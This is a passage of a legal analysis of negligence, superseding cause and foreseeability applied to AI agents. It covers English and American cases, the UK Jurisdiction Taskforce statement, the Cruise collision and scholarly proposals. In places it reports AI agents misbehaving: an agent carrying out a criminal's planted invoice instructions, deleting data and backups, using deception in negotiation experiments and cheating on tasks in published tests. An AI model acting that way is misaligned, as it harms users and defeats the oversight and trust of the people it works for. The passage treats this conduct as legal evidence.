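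New York's highest court reasoned similarly in *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp.* (1980). A driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication had a seizure and drove into a roadworks site. The car threw Derdiarian, a worker there, into a container of boiling liquid, and he caught fire. The contractor, Felix, blamed the driver. The court held that a jury could find Felix liable for failing to secure the site properly, because a car hitting the workers was the danger a barrier should have guarded against. Felix did not have to foresee the seizure or the boiling liquid, since the "precise manner of the event need not be anticipated".

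Two years earlier, in *Ventricelli v. Kinney System Rent A Car*, the same court had excused a company that rented out a car whose boot lid would not stay shut. The customer was standing behind the parked car, trying to close the lid, when another driver ran into him. The court thought he might have been standing there anyway, perhaps to load the boot. A faulty lid is dangerous mainly because it can fly up and block the driver's view.

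Kowert argues that the superseding cause doctrine has largely become a question of ordinary foreseeability. The doctrine developed when judges could not divide a loss, so a slightly careless defendant had to pay for everything or nothing. A jury can now assign that defendant 10 per cent of the fault. Kowert seems right about the trend but exaggerates how far it has gone. In *Exxon Co. v. Sofec* (1996), the US Supreme Court found that at least 44 of the 46 states with comparative fault still applied the doctrine. It also upheld a ruling that a captain's bad navigation, not the failed mooring that had set his tanker adrift, was the sole legal cause of its grounding.

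Some courts still give extra weight to an intervening act that is a crime. In *Kent v. Commonwealth* (2002), a Massachusetts court held that the parole board was not liable for releasing a murderer who later shot a police officer. An AI company sued by a customer over harm a hacker caused would cite *Kent*, and the customer would cite *Derdiarian*.

### English decisions on strangers and vandals

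English judges have focused more on whether the defendant was supposed to control the wrongdoer than on the wrongdoer's motives. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), seven young offenders escaped at night from a working party on an island in Poole Harbour, took a yacht and damaged another belonging to the claimant. The claimant alleged that the officers in charge had gone to bed. The Home Office argued that it could not be liable for the deliberate acts of others. The House of Lords held that it could be, on the assumption that the officers had been careless. Lord Reid said that a defendant remains liable for the results of an intervening human act only if that act was very likely to happen, and offenders escaping from an island were very likely to take a boat.

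Lord Reid's "very likely" test in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* requires more than foreseeability, which helps defendants. But the officers' whole job was to control the boys. An AI company has little control over hackers and a good deal over what its agent can do, so the case gives stronger support for holding the company liable when it leaves an agent unsupervised than for holding it liable whenever a criminal attacks one.

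*Empress Car Co v National Rivers Authority* (1998) is stricter. The company kept a diesel tank in a yard that drained into a river. It had run a pipe past the tank's protective wall, and the tap had no lock. Somebody, perhaps a vandal, opened the tap, and the House of Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing the pollution. Lord Hoffmann distinguished ordinary events such as vandalism, which are a familiar fact of life even if nobody could have foreseen the particular one, from extraordinary events, which might include a terrorist attack. By that test, an AI agent's occasional destructive mistake is surely ordinary by now.

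However, *Empress* concerned a strict pollution offence, and Lord Hoffmann said that what counts as a cause depends on why someone is asking. If a thief steals a radio from a parked car, a criminal court will say that the thief caused the loss, though the owner's wife may fairly blame the owner for leaving it there again. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords confined *Empress* to its statutory setting. Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who injected himself and died. The Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the man was an informed adult who had freely chosen to inject. *Empress* would therefore help a claimant mainly if Parliament passed a strict liability law for AI with a similar purpose.

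### The argument that a machine's act can be superseding

Kennedy escaped conviction because another person made a choice. If an AI agent also chooses its own steps, its developer may hope to escape in the same way. Karnow, a technology lawyer who later became a judge, made an early and thorough version of the argument. He imagined Alef, a future system for air traffic control, and reasoned roughly as follows:

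1. A defendant is liable only for a type of harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. A general expectation that software will go wrong somehow is not enough.
2. Alef consists of many small programs. Aircraft makers, pilots, controllers and other programs write them, and the mixture changes all the time.
3. Alef handles a new problem by comparing it with old ones, and will sometimes choose a bad comparison. It might read an aircraft's sudden descent as a fuel problem when the aircraft had nearly collided with another.
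4. Engineers can forbid a mistake once they know about it, but they cannot list the mistakes in advance. Enough blanket restrictions to prevent them all would destroy the point of having Alef.
5. Nobody in particular could therefore have foreseen or prevented the mistake, short of banning such systems.

Karnow concluded that courts should treat Alef's misjudgments as superseding causes, like unexpected fog or storms. So that victims could still be compensated, he proposed a registry that would certify agents and insure against the harm they caused, at premiums that rose with the risk. In *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence* (2013), he still thought negligence and strict liability would probably fail to reach companies that sell or use autonomous robots.

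The insurance proposal exposes a weakness in the argument. Karnow wrote that insurers could predict an agent's risk much as they predict other risks. If so, the rate and type of an agent's failures are foreseeable, as in the earlier worked example on reasonable care. The argument's last two steps also depend on how much engineers knew in 1996. Karnow calls foreseeability a moving target, and every published incident makes it harder for the next defendant to claim that the same sort of mistake was unimaginable.

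*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) describes a version of this argument that requires only one learning system. The system's behaviour depends partly on its experiences after it leaves the designers. Even careful designers cannot control or predict those experiences, so they cannot foresee how the system will act. A court could therefore treat the experiences as a superseding cause of the harm. Karnow's claim is slightly different because it treats the system's decision as the intervening event.

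Scherer warned that treating a machine's act as an intervening cause might leave victims with no way to recover their losses, and also supplied much of the argument against treating it that way. Companies want systems that find solutions people would miss. For example, C-Path, a program for studying breast cancer, found that the tissue around a tumour predicted a patient's outlook better than the cancer cells did, contrary to prevailing medical opinion. The designers of such a system intend it to be capable of surprising results, even if they may not intend a specific one.

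Kowert replied to Scherer with examples, including one in which a robot butler learns its owner's racist prejudices and attacks a black delivery driver. The developer could argue that it could not have known how the butler would develop. Kowert thinks this argument would fail under *Derdiarian*, because the developer only had to foresee that owners might misuse the robot, not how the robot would respond. The developer would do better to contest breach, since a low probability of harm (the P in Hand's formula) may not justify an expensive precaution. Kowert compares the developer to a motorist with the right of way, who should watch for drivers running a stop sign but need not slow down at every junction.

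This is persuasive about owners who misuse robots but less helpful about Alef, where no person misbehaved and the machine's own judgment is the only possible superseding cause.

### Why a machine's choice differs from a person's

*Kennedy* shows why the developer's comparison with a human decision-maker is weak. A free and informed adult takes over responsibility for what follows, and the law can hold them to account. An AI agent makes no free and informed choice in the legal sense and cannot be sued or punished, so if its act superseded the developer's carelessness, responsibility would pass to nobody.

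Karnow could answer that storms make no free choices either, and nobody can sue one, yet an extraordinary storm can still relieve a careless builder of liability. That is a fair answer, and the storm suits his argument better than the human decision-maker does. But a storm comes from outside the builder's work, whereas a maker's carelessness does harm through the agent's conduct. Nobody would say that a careless brake manufacturer escapes liability because the brakes intervened. The German courts reasoned similarly when they refused to let a lorry's holder treat its breakdown as an outside event.

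The American judge Richard Posner wrote in *Jutzi-Johnson v. United States* (2001) that superseding cause does not apply when the defendant's duty was to guard against the very conduct that occurred. In his example, a zoo that lets a tiger escape cannot blame the tiger for mauling people. By the same reasoning, a company that releases an agent able to act without approval has taken on the risk of the agent's unapproved acts, at least if the company was careless about that risk.

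The company's liability still has limits. Suppose it was careless only in letting the agent delete files without confirmation, and the agent instead infers from the accounts that a customer is ill and mentions it in an email to a supplier. The company would probably not be liable for omitting the prompt, because a deletion prompt does not prevent disclosure. Under section 34, the result is the same whether a program or a clerk sent the email, so the court need not call the machine's act superseding. The outcome then depends largely on how broadly a court describes the risk, which is a question about foreseeability.

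### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's answer

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, addressed intervening causes in a statement it published on 7 July 2026. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement. It does not bind any court, but judges have few AI cases to consult, and in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, Pinsent Masons predicts that it will be highly influential.

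The taskforce treats misuse by a bad actor differently from the system's own acts. It thinks a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for misuse unless the AI was "obviously dangerous", or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the facts would have to be for it to be liable. Freshfields reports the comparison with a knife manufacturer, who knows that some customers may stab people but is not generally liable when one does, because the criminal's independent decision usually breaks the chain of causation.

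When the AI acts autonomously, by contrast, the taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The outcome would depend on the system's abilities and limits, how autonomous it was, and how closely somebody supervised it or should have. Since the taskforce generally leaves losses that are nobody's fault with the victim, "highly likely" is best read as a view about causation in cases where somebody was careless, rather than as support for something close to strict liability.

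Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that the taskforce compared an autonomous AI to a child. A child's limited autonomy does not usually break the chain of causation, even when the child acts deliberately. Schools supervise small children because they do unexpected things. In *Carmarthenshire County Council v Lewis* (1955), the House of Lords held the council liable after a four-year-old wandered out of a nursery school onto a busy road and a lorry driver died swerving to avoid him.

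Mandagere also reports that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure hard to predict. This can be reconciled with the focus on "acts of the kind in question", and with *Derdiarian*, if the manner of failure matters mainly to breach. A programmer who could not have imagined a fault may have had no reason to take the precaution that would have stopped it. But if the programmer was careless and the kind of harm was foreseeable, the odd way it came about should not be an excuse.

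The invoice attack falls between the taskforce's two categories, because a criminal started it and the agent carried it out. The knife comparison doesn't fit well, since a knife cannot act on a stranger's written instructions. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* says the taskforce thought that developers could be liable where they had created a "source of danger". *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), an older English case, shows how this might work. A driver left a horse-drawn van unattended in a busy street. A boy threw a stone, the horses bolted, and a policeman was hurt stopping them. The Court of Appeal held the van's owners liable despite the boy's mischief. An unattended agent is in much the same position as the horses if it can erase accounts and any document it reads can set it off.

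Even if the rule on intervening causes favours the claimant, they must still prove factual cause. The Law Gazette reports that the statement warned of "liability gaps" in proving factual cause.

### Attributing the agent's act to somebody

In *The Phantom Agent*, a paper from CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics, Gervais and Nay (2026) ask whose act an agent's conduct should count as. The law already attributes intentions to companies, which have no minds, and binds employers to acts they did not know their employees had done. Gervais and Nay would likewise attribute an agent's conduct to the people and firms behind it, treating the AI as "the means of attribution, not its target" rather than as a legal person.

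Gervais and Nay suggest that courts consider five factors when deciding whether to treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose:

- how much the agent initiated for itself
- how persistently it pursued its goal
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting was

They argue that if the law ignores the agent's behaviour, each human can use its autonomy "as an excuse", and that attribution prevents this.

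They also tested AI agents in fifty trials in which one obstacle followed another. No agent drifted from its assigned goal, though some gave up on carrying it out. Under severe constraints, agents switched programming languages or wrote cryptographic code by hand, without anyone suggesting it. In a separate experiment, agents used deception to negotiate better terms. This evidence may matter more than the theory for superseding cause, because a company that knows agents improvise around obstacles cannot easily say that improvisation was unforeseeable.

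Gervais and Nay compare AI with dangerous animals. The law holds keepers liable for the harm these animals cause without deciding what the animal intended. Gervais and Nay think holding humans responsible is at least as workable for AI, because engineers design an AI's objectives but not an animal's.

Attribution establishes whose conduct the deletion was, but a negligence claimant must still show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Gervais and Nay accept that fault-based liability will often be insufficient and mention compulsory insurance and compensation funds as alternatives. An English court would also resist part of the comparison with employees. The taskforce says nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because vicarious liability is liability for another person's wrong. The claimant would have to rely on the company's own carelessness or on a duty the company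 could not delegate, such as a hospital's duty to its patients.

An employer is generally liable for an employee's small detour during a delivery, but not for a "frolic", when the employee goes off on private business. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) extends this distinction to what Yao calls autonomous drift, in which an agent changes its own intermediate goals and acts without checking with the user. The agent has then left the job the user authorised, which may relieve the user of responsibility. Yao also applies strict product liability to drift, so responsibility moves towards the developer. The interaction log would show where the agent departed from the plan.

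The comparison is imperfect, because an agent has no business of its own to pursue. When it deletes a folder to tidy a drive, it is still doing the user's job, only badly. But Yao is right that an agent's unexpected act can be a good reason to excuse one defendant without being a reason to excuse them all, which the superseding-cause argument tends to obscure.

According to *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), a California statute, AB 316, bars defendants from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

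### The Cruise collision

A real accident involved both kinds of intervening cause. On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the light when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Nissan's driver fled. The taxi braked but ran her over and stopped with her underneath. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over, and the car dragged her about 20 feet at around seven miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries and reached a settlement with Cruise, so no court decided who was liable.

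Cruise's most obvious argument would have been that the Nissan's driver caused everything. Whether that driver counts as an intervening cause depends on when Cruise was careless. If its mistake was moving the car after stopping, the Nissan's collision had already happened, so it was not an intervening cause. If its mistake was designing a poor collision response months earlier, the Nissan's collision came between the design and the injury. Section 34 rightly does not make liability depend on which date is chosen. Engineers write collision-response software to handle crashes, including those that other drivers cause. Cruise would have been in the same position as Felix, the contractor with the unprotected roadworks.

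Cruise could also have argued that the car's unexpected misreading was a superseding cause. This would have been weak even by Karnow's standards, because the car followed a designed procedure rather than producing a strange solution to a new problem. It did so on a wrong reading of its sensors, which engineers know can happen.

The claimant's harder task would have been to prove carelessness. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, since a car that stops in a traffic lane is a hazard. She would have had to show that a reasonable company would have made the car stay still until somebody could rule out a person underneath. Consultants working for Cruise's lawyers concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay put after a crash like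 this one. The recall shows that the precaution was feasible, although American courts generally do not let claimants use a later repair to prove negligence.

The injuries may also have different legal causes. Suppose they cost $6 million in total, doctors can tell them apart, and even a careful driver in the taxi's position would have run her over.

| Injury | The Nissan's driver | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
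| First impact, $1 million | Liable | Not liable |
| Being run over, $2 million | Liable | Not liable |
| Being dragged, $3 million | Probably liable | Liable if its collision response was careless |

The Nissan's driver would be liable for the second injury because a person thrown into traffic is likely to be hit again. The driver's liability for the dragging is less certain. Under section 442, the driver could argue that it is extraordinary for a car to stop on top of somebody and then start moving again. Under section 34, further injury by another vehicle seems to be one of the risks of knocking a pedestrian into its path, so both defendants would probably be liable for the $3 million.

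If doctors could not separate the injuries, Cruise's share might grow. An American court could put the burden of dividing the harm on the defendants, as the judge did in *Stringfellow*, and could then hold Cruise liable for the whole $6 million. An English rule that Mandagere describes could have a similar effect. Where several wrongdoers together caused the damage, a claimant need only show that each one's negligence materially contributed to it. The woman's decision to cross against the light might reduce the award under the rules for sharing fault. Because the Nissan's driver was gone, she would probably have had to bear most of the loss that a court did not assign to Cruise.

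## Foreseeability: how specifically must the harm have been expected?

A careless company is liable in negligence only for harm of a kind that a reasonable person in its position would have expected. Whether the harm meets this test depends on how it is described, and the two sides' descriptions may both be accurate. The bookkeeping customer will say that an agent damaged data it could reach, which anyone might have expected. The software company will say that its agent mistook a live folder for duplicates because of an odd pattern in the file names and then went through the backups, which nobody could have expected.

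| Description of the loss | Could a careful company have expected it? | What the description tells the company to do |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent does some harm | Yes | Nothing in particular, short of not using agents |
| An agent damages data it can reach | Yes | Limit its permissions and keep backups out of its reach |
| An agent told to tidy a drive deletes a folder that somebody needs | Probably | Make it ask before deleting |
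| This agent misreads these file names and then erases these backups | No | Nothing, because nobody would have thought of it |

Claimants argue for a general description of the harm, near the top of the table, and defendants for a detailed one, near the bottom. Every harm would be foreseeable under the top row's description and none under the bottom row's, since nobody can predict an accident in all its detail. Judges therefore have to choose a description in between, and they have seldom explained how they do it.

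### Burning oil, an exploding lamp and a vat of cyanide

For forty years after a 1921 case called *Polemis*, English judges could avoid deciding how specifically a harm must have been foreseeable. In that case, stevedores carelessly let a board fall into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark that lit petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Nobody could have anticipated the spark, though a falling board was fairly likely to cause some damage. The Court of Appeal held the ship's charterers liable for the whole loss because it was a direct result of the carelessness.

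The Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from Australia, rejected that rule in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), known as *The Wagon Mound* after the ship involved. Furnace oil leaked from the ship and spread across Sydney Harbour to a wharf where Morts Dock's men were welding. Molten metal set light to cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The spill also directly caused oil to congeal on the dock's slipways, but Morts Dock claimed nothing for that.

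Viscount Simonds held that the defendant was not liable in negligence for the fire because the damage had to be "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen", and fire was a different kind of damage from the foreseeable fouling. He thought it unjust to hold a person liable for every grave consequence merely because some trivial damage was foreseeable. He also warned against judging by hindsight.

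If he had described the harm as damage to a wharf from spilled oil, Morts Dock would have had a much better case. The word "kind" does not determine which description is right.

Two years later, in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords described the harm more broadly. In 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended inside a canvas tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp into the tent to explore. The younger boy knocked it into the hole, where it broke. The paraffin vapour exploded and burned him severely. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, and the Scottish courts rejected his claim.

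The House of Lords allowed the appeal. Lord Reid said that the lamp was a known source of danger that had "behaved in an unpredictable way", and that this was no defence. The boy suffered burns, the kind of injury a child playing with a paraffin lamp might suffer. Lord Jenkins thought the distinction between burning and exploding too fine, because it would let a boy recover if he tipped a lamp over his clothes but not if it exploded in his face. Under Lord Reid's reasoning, however, a defendant who carelessly let children stand near a tea urn would not be liable if the ceiling fell on the urn and they were scalded, because the falling ceiling, not the carelessness, would be the cause of the injury.

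In November of the same year, the Court of Appeal went back to a narrow description of the harm in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). A factory worker let the cover of a vat slip into molten cyanide at about 800°C. The splash hurt nobody, but a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned Doughty, who was standing nearby. The cover was made of asbestos and cement, and at that temperature it gave off water, which turned to steam. Factories had used such covers for years without anyone knowing this would happen. The judges accepted that a splash was foreseeable but would not treat the eruption as a kind of splash, so Doughty lost.

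*Hughes* and *Doughty* are hard to reconcile. The best explanation is probably that everybody knows a paraffin lamp can burn a child, whereas there was no reason to think the cover was dangerous. But everybody also knew the vat was dangerous, so a judge who described the foreseeable harm as "burns from molten cyanide" could have found for Doughty.

An agent with permission to erase records is much more like the lamp. The company knows that the agent can destroy data, so it should not matter if the agent does so in an unexpected way. A company could better rely on *Doughty* if it had given its agent permission only to read the records. Suppose the agent's searches overloaded an old server in a way nobody knew was possible, and the server corrupted its own files. The company could then argue that the danger itself was unknown.

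American courts have been at least as willing to ignore strange details. In a 1949 Mississippi case, a young man was cleaning coin-operated machines with petrol in a small room with an open-flame gas heater. A rat ran out of a machine with its fur soaked in petrol, caught fire at the heater and ran back, causing an explosion that killed him. The court held his employer liable because petrol vapour near a flame was an obvious danger. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) applies this reasoning to AI, comparing a system's odd behaviour to the rat, as an unforeseeable route to a foreseeable danger. The comparison works well when people would recognise the danger without knowing anything about AI, as with an agent that controls a gas valve. It is less helpful when the only known danger is that the agent may do something odd, because someone still has to specify what kind of harm that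 would lead to.

Whether a harm counts as foreseeable also depends on the evidence. The owners of two ships damaged in the Sydney harbour fire sued separately, and in 1966 the Privy Council held the same defendant liable to them. This time there was evidence that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a small risk of the oil catching fire. Morts Dock had good reason not to prove this in the first case, because its own men were welding above the oil, and if the ship's engineer should have foreseen a fire, so should they. In New South Wales at the time, a claimant's own carelessness defeated the whole claim.

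### Why the stage of the claim matters

In England, a judge normally decides every part of a negligence claim. In the United States, a judge decides some parts and a jury decides others, and both consider foreseeability. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) distinguishes three stages.

At the duty stage, a judge asks whether the defendant had to take care not to harm people like the claimant. This is a question of law, so a judge who decides that the harm was unforeseeable can end the case before trial.

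The jury normally decides breach, and the foreseeable harm is described broadly. Jurors ask what risks a reasonable person would have seen in the conduct, and how likely and serious those risks were. Abungu borrows an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because both exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

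The jury normally decides legal cause too, but here it asks whether the actual injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk. Abungu says that a claim can fail at this stage because the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was unexpected. But courts can be generous, as some of the decisions Abungu cites show. In one, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court held that the death was foreseeable.

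American judges have argued about foreseeability at the duty stage since *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard accidentally made a passenger drop a parcel of fireworks, which exploded and led to Helen Palsgraf's injury some distance away. Judge Cardozo, for the majority of New York's highest court, held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to her. Judge Andrews, dissenting, would have treated foreseeability as part of legal cause and left it to the jury.

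The states still differ. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty stage. Oregon effectively presumes it is satisfied. Iowa and Nebraska also start by presuming a duty, which strong policy reasons can displace. New York judges examine the particular facts, including the relationship between the parties and how the risk arose. Kentucky's courts used to do something similar but stopped, largely because trial judges were dismissing too many claims without a jury.

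In Abungu's main example, a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule operations, the agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. A New York judge might ask at the outset whether the developer could have foreseen this scheduling error. The developer would answer that the error arose from an unpredictable interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. If the judge agreed, no jury would hear whether the developer had tested the agent properly. In Wisconsin, a jury would probably hear the evidence about testing and then decide whether the death was the sort of harm that better testing should have prevented.

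### Can the kind of harm itself be unforeseeable?

Nobody seriously expects a claimant to show that the developer could have predicted every step an agent took. Scholars disagree about whether AI can cause kinds of harm that nobody could have foreseen.

Rachum-Twaig, in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020), argues that an AI system's unpredictability can make the harm it causes unforeseeable. If designers could predict every choice a machine would have to make, they could write the choices down in advance and would not need AI. Adding enough fixed rules to prevent every surprise would defeat the purpose of using AI, as Karnow also argued. Rachum-Twaig accepts that the law generally requires only the type of harm to be foreseeable. If a self-driving car goes through a red light for no reason anyone can explain, the resulting injuries are still foreseeable. Rachum-Twaig's argument is about more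 capable systems, which might eventually cause almost any type of harm.

This conclusion comes partly from Rachum-Twaig's definition of "AI" as programs whose behaviour people inherently cannot foresee or explain. The article acknowledges that this may not describe the systems of 2020. Its examples also suggest harms that a careful designer could have listed in advance. A personal assistant discloses its owner's medical and financial details, and a home-security robot mistakes a family member for a burglar and locks them in. A designer who gives a robot control of the locks should consider that it might lock in the wrong person, even though both harms are unusual for a household product.

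*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025), by contrast, argues that harm from current systems is foreseeable, because negligence requires only that a category of harm be foreseeable and everybody knows that AI makes mistakes. On this view, someone who relies on an agent is taking a known risk, and the court should ask whether that risk was reasonable, much as it would with a doctor who chooses a risky treatment. A careful person would take the agent's unpredictability into account when deciding whether to rely on it.

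Herbosch limits this argument to present systems, on the assumption that they are "weak" AI. Such systems are built for specific tasks that can go wrong in fairly obvious ways. A system that reads scans may miss a tumour, and a self-driving car may crash. "Strong" AI, with general abilities, might cause harm so unexpected that even its category was unforeseeable. Herbosch expects the distinction between weak and strong AI to blur as agents take on more tasks.

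That exception already matters more than it did when the article appeared. A company can now give the same agent a spreadsheet, a software project and an email account, so the agent's task is no longer much help in predicting how it might cause harm. Its permissions are a better guide. An agent that can send email can disclose secrets or defame somebody, and one that can make payments can lose money. Even a general agent can act only through the tools it has, including any access it obtains for itself. A company can usually list the main dangers by going through those tools, though some harms, such as those from persuading people, are harder to list this way.

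Abungu reports that Weil, when discussing legal cause, would also hold developers liable if they should have anticipated the general risk, even if they could not have anticipated the specific harm. But Weil does not think this would make negligence adequate, since courts seldom ask whether a company should have built a system at all. The strict liability he prefers also depends on foreseeability. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he suggests using the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, which must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. The court would consider the activity's general danger, so exactly how the harm occurred would matter much less.

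### Abungu's argument from design choices

Abungu thinks these scholars show that a claim can succeed even if the system was unpredictable, but do not fully explain why unpredictability should lead the law to make foreseeability easier to prove. Abungu proposes that the reason is that developers chose to make their systems unpredictable.

The argument relies on abstraction, an engineer's decision about what to leave out of a problem. An engineer who designs a coffee machine specifies water and beans as inputs and coffee as the output, but not where the water comes from. Similarly, according to Abungu, developers of modern AI specify a goal and let the system find a way to reach it. They could have used decision trees, written rules or small neural networks, which are easier to understand, but they chose large, opaque models because those perform better. Since they benefited from that choice,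 they should not be able to use the resulting unpredictability as a defence.

Abungu answers three objections. The first is that opacity is a natural property of complex systems. Abungu replies that developers chose to build such systems, often knowing the risks. The second is that companies spend money on making models easier to understand, which Abungu regards as an attempt to repair a problem the companies created. Developers might also say that everybody in the industry builds systems this way. This is not a complete answer, because courts have long held that a whole industry's usual practice can be careless.

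Abungu's argument is weakest in its list of alternatives. A decision tree cannot adjust a hospital's operating schedule as the day changes, or reconcile three years of accounts from scanned receipts. For most work people give to agents, the real alternative to an unpredictable system is no agent. The argument therefore leads back to whether it was reasonable to carry on the activity at all, which courts rarely decide in negligence cases. Choosing an unpredictable design is also not careless in itself, just as it is not careless in itself to choose a powerful drug with known side effects.

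The argument is stronger as a point about knowledge. A developer that deliberately gives up control over how its system reaches a goal knows that the system will sometimes choose a bad route, so it cannot claim to be surprised when this happens. For the harm to be foreseeable, the developer must also know roughly what damage a bad route could do.

Abungu also compares the proposal with cases in which a defendant's own conduct made the claimant's case harder to prove. In one, a father and son drowned, unseen, in the pool of a California motel that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign. The court made the motel prove that its failings had not caused the deaths, because a lifeguard would have been a witness. That reasoning supports making a developer explain its agent's behaviour, especially if the developer failed to keep proper logs. It less clearly supports relaxing the foreseeability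 requirement, which concerns what the developer should have known before the accident.

The proposal itself is more modest than the argument behind it:

1. Courts should keep the existing law wherever it already treats claimants favourably, as in Oregon.
2. Where judges examine detailed facts at the duty stage, they should use a broad category instead. An AI developer would owe a duty in respect of any personal injury that resulted from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of its agent. Misalignment here means that the agent pursued aims in conflict with what people intended. In states such as Iowa, judges would still be able to deny a duty on policy grounds, but only in extraordinary cases, such as those involving national security.
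3. Juries should go on examining the particular facts when they decide breach and legal cause.

In the hospital case, the judge would hold that the developer owed the patient a duty, because an agent's malfunction caused the patient's death. The jury would then decide whether the developer had been careless and whether the death was a foreseeable result.

The proposal covers only agents that work with little or no human oversight, only claims against developers, and only personal injury. Abungu gives the usual reason for the last limit: the law puts people's bodies and minds above their money. The limit also makes the proposal easier to accept, since one faulty agent could cause small financial losses to millions of people. But the proposal would not help the bookkeeping customer, who lost £40,000 and was not hurt, or cover most of the damage that agents working only on computers are likely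 to do.

### If every harm counts as misbehaviour

"Misuse, misalignment or malfunction" covers nearly every way an agent could injure somebody. If all such injuries are foreseeable, foreseeability no longer limits liability. Rachum-Twaig had already raised this problem in 2020. A test narrow enough to limit liability might excuse a great deal of harm, while one broad enough to cover every harm would make people liable for risks they could not have avoided.

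Abungu replies that a duty does not guarantee liability. The claimant must still have suffered a physical injury and must prove breach and legal cause. A developer can defend itself at those stages by showing that it designed, tested and deployed the agent carefully.

Suppose a delivery company's agent malfunctions and sends a customer a reminder at three in the morning. The customer gets up to look at it, trips on the stairs and breaks a hip. Under the proposal, the agent's developer owed the customer a duty because a malfunction led to a personal injury. A jury could still find that the developer had tested the agent properly. Or it could find that the developer was careless not to block messages at night, but only because they would wake people up, not because someone might fall downstairs.

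The reply therefore works for the question of duty. But the jury in this example could just as easily say that a malfunctioning agent disturbed a customer at night and the customer was hurt, which sounds foreseeable. Abungu has moved the choice of description from the judge to the jury without saying how the jury should make it. This helps claimants, who at least get a hearing, but two juries could still reach opposite verdicts on the same facts.

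A better limit is to ask what a careful person could have done with the description. Someone told only that "an agent may misbehave" could do little except keep it switched off, whereas someone told that "an agent may damage data it can reach" could restrict its access. This test is close to section 29 of the *Restatement (Third)*, which limits liability to the risks that made the conduct careless. Section 34 applies the same rule to intervening causes. A claimant who says the software company should have kept the backups out of the agent's reach has to describe the danger this precaution guards against, which is the loss of data. It doesn't matter why the agent deleted the folder, but it would matter if the agent had instead used its access to the backups to email one customer's accounts to another, because that is a different danger and calls for at least partly different precautions.

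Yao accepts that a broad description of the harm can help to establish that somebody owed a duty of care, but points out that it does not show how to allocate fault among several parties. By now the developer, the software company and the bookkeeping firm could all have foreseen that an agent might delete something important. If that were the whole test, all three would be in the same position, even though the developer built the model, the software company gave it access to the backups and the bookkeeping firm only asked it to tidy a drive. To divide the £40,000, the court would have to look at what each of them controlled and failed to do.

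### Incident lists and test results as notice

A company's knowledge also depends on what others have published. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In early December, the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents built on different models cheated on their tasks across 25 test scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent.

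Lawyers would use such material to prove notice, meaning that the defendant knew or should have known of a danger. Until someone has reported a certain kind of failure, a claimant has to argue that agents generally make mistakes. After that, the claimant can describe the harm more narrowly by pointing to an agent that did much the same thing. A narrower description also helps to prove breach, because it usually suggests a particular precaution.

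Even the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's tests, 0.8 per cent of runs, is enough to make cheating foreseeable. At that rate, if the runs are independent, an agent has a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs. A company that uses the agent every day can hardly say that nobody could have expected it to cheat.

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI systems that invent court cases, which some lawyers have cited. Lawyers punished for this have pleaded that the system was a black box. The paper argues that if invention is a calculable consequence of how a model is built and what it receives as input, it is a foreseeable engineering risk rather than an accident. This is more persuasive against a developer, which might be able to do the calculation, than against a lawyer, who could not. The lawyer should still have known of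 the risk, because courts have publicly punished many others for the same mistake.

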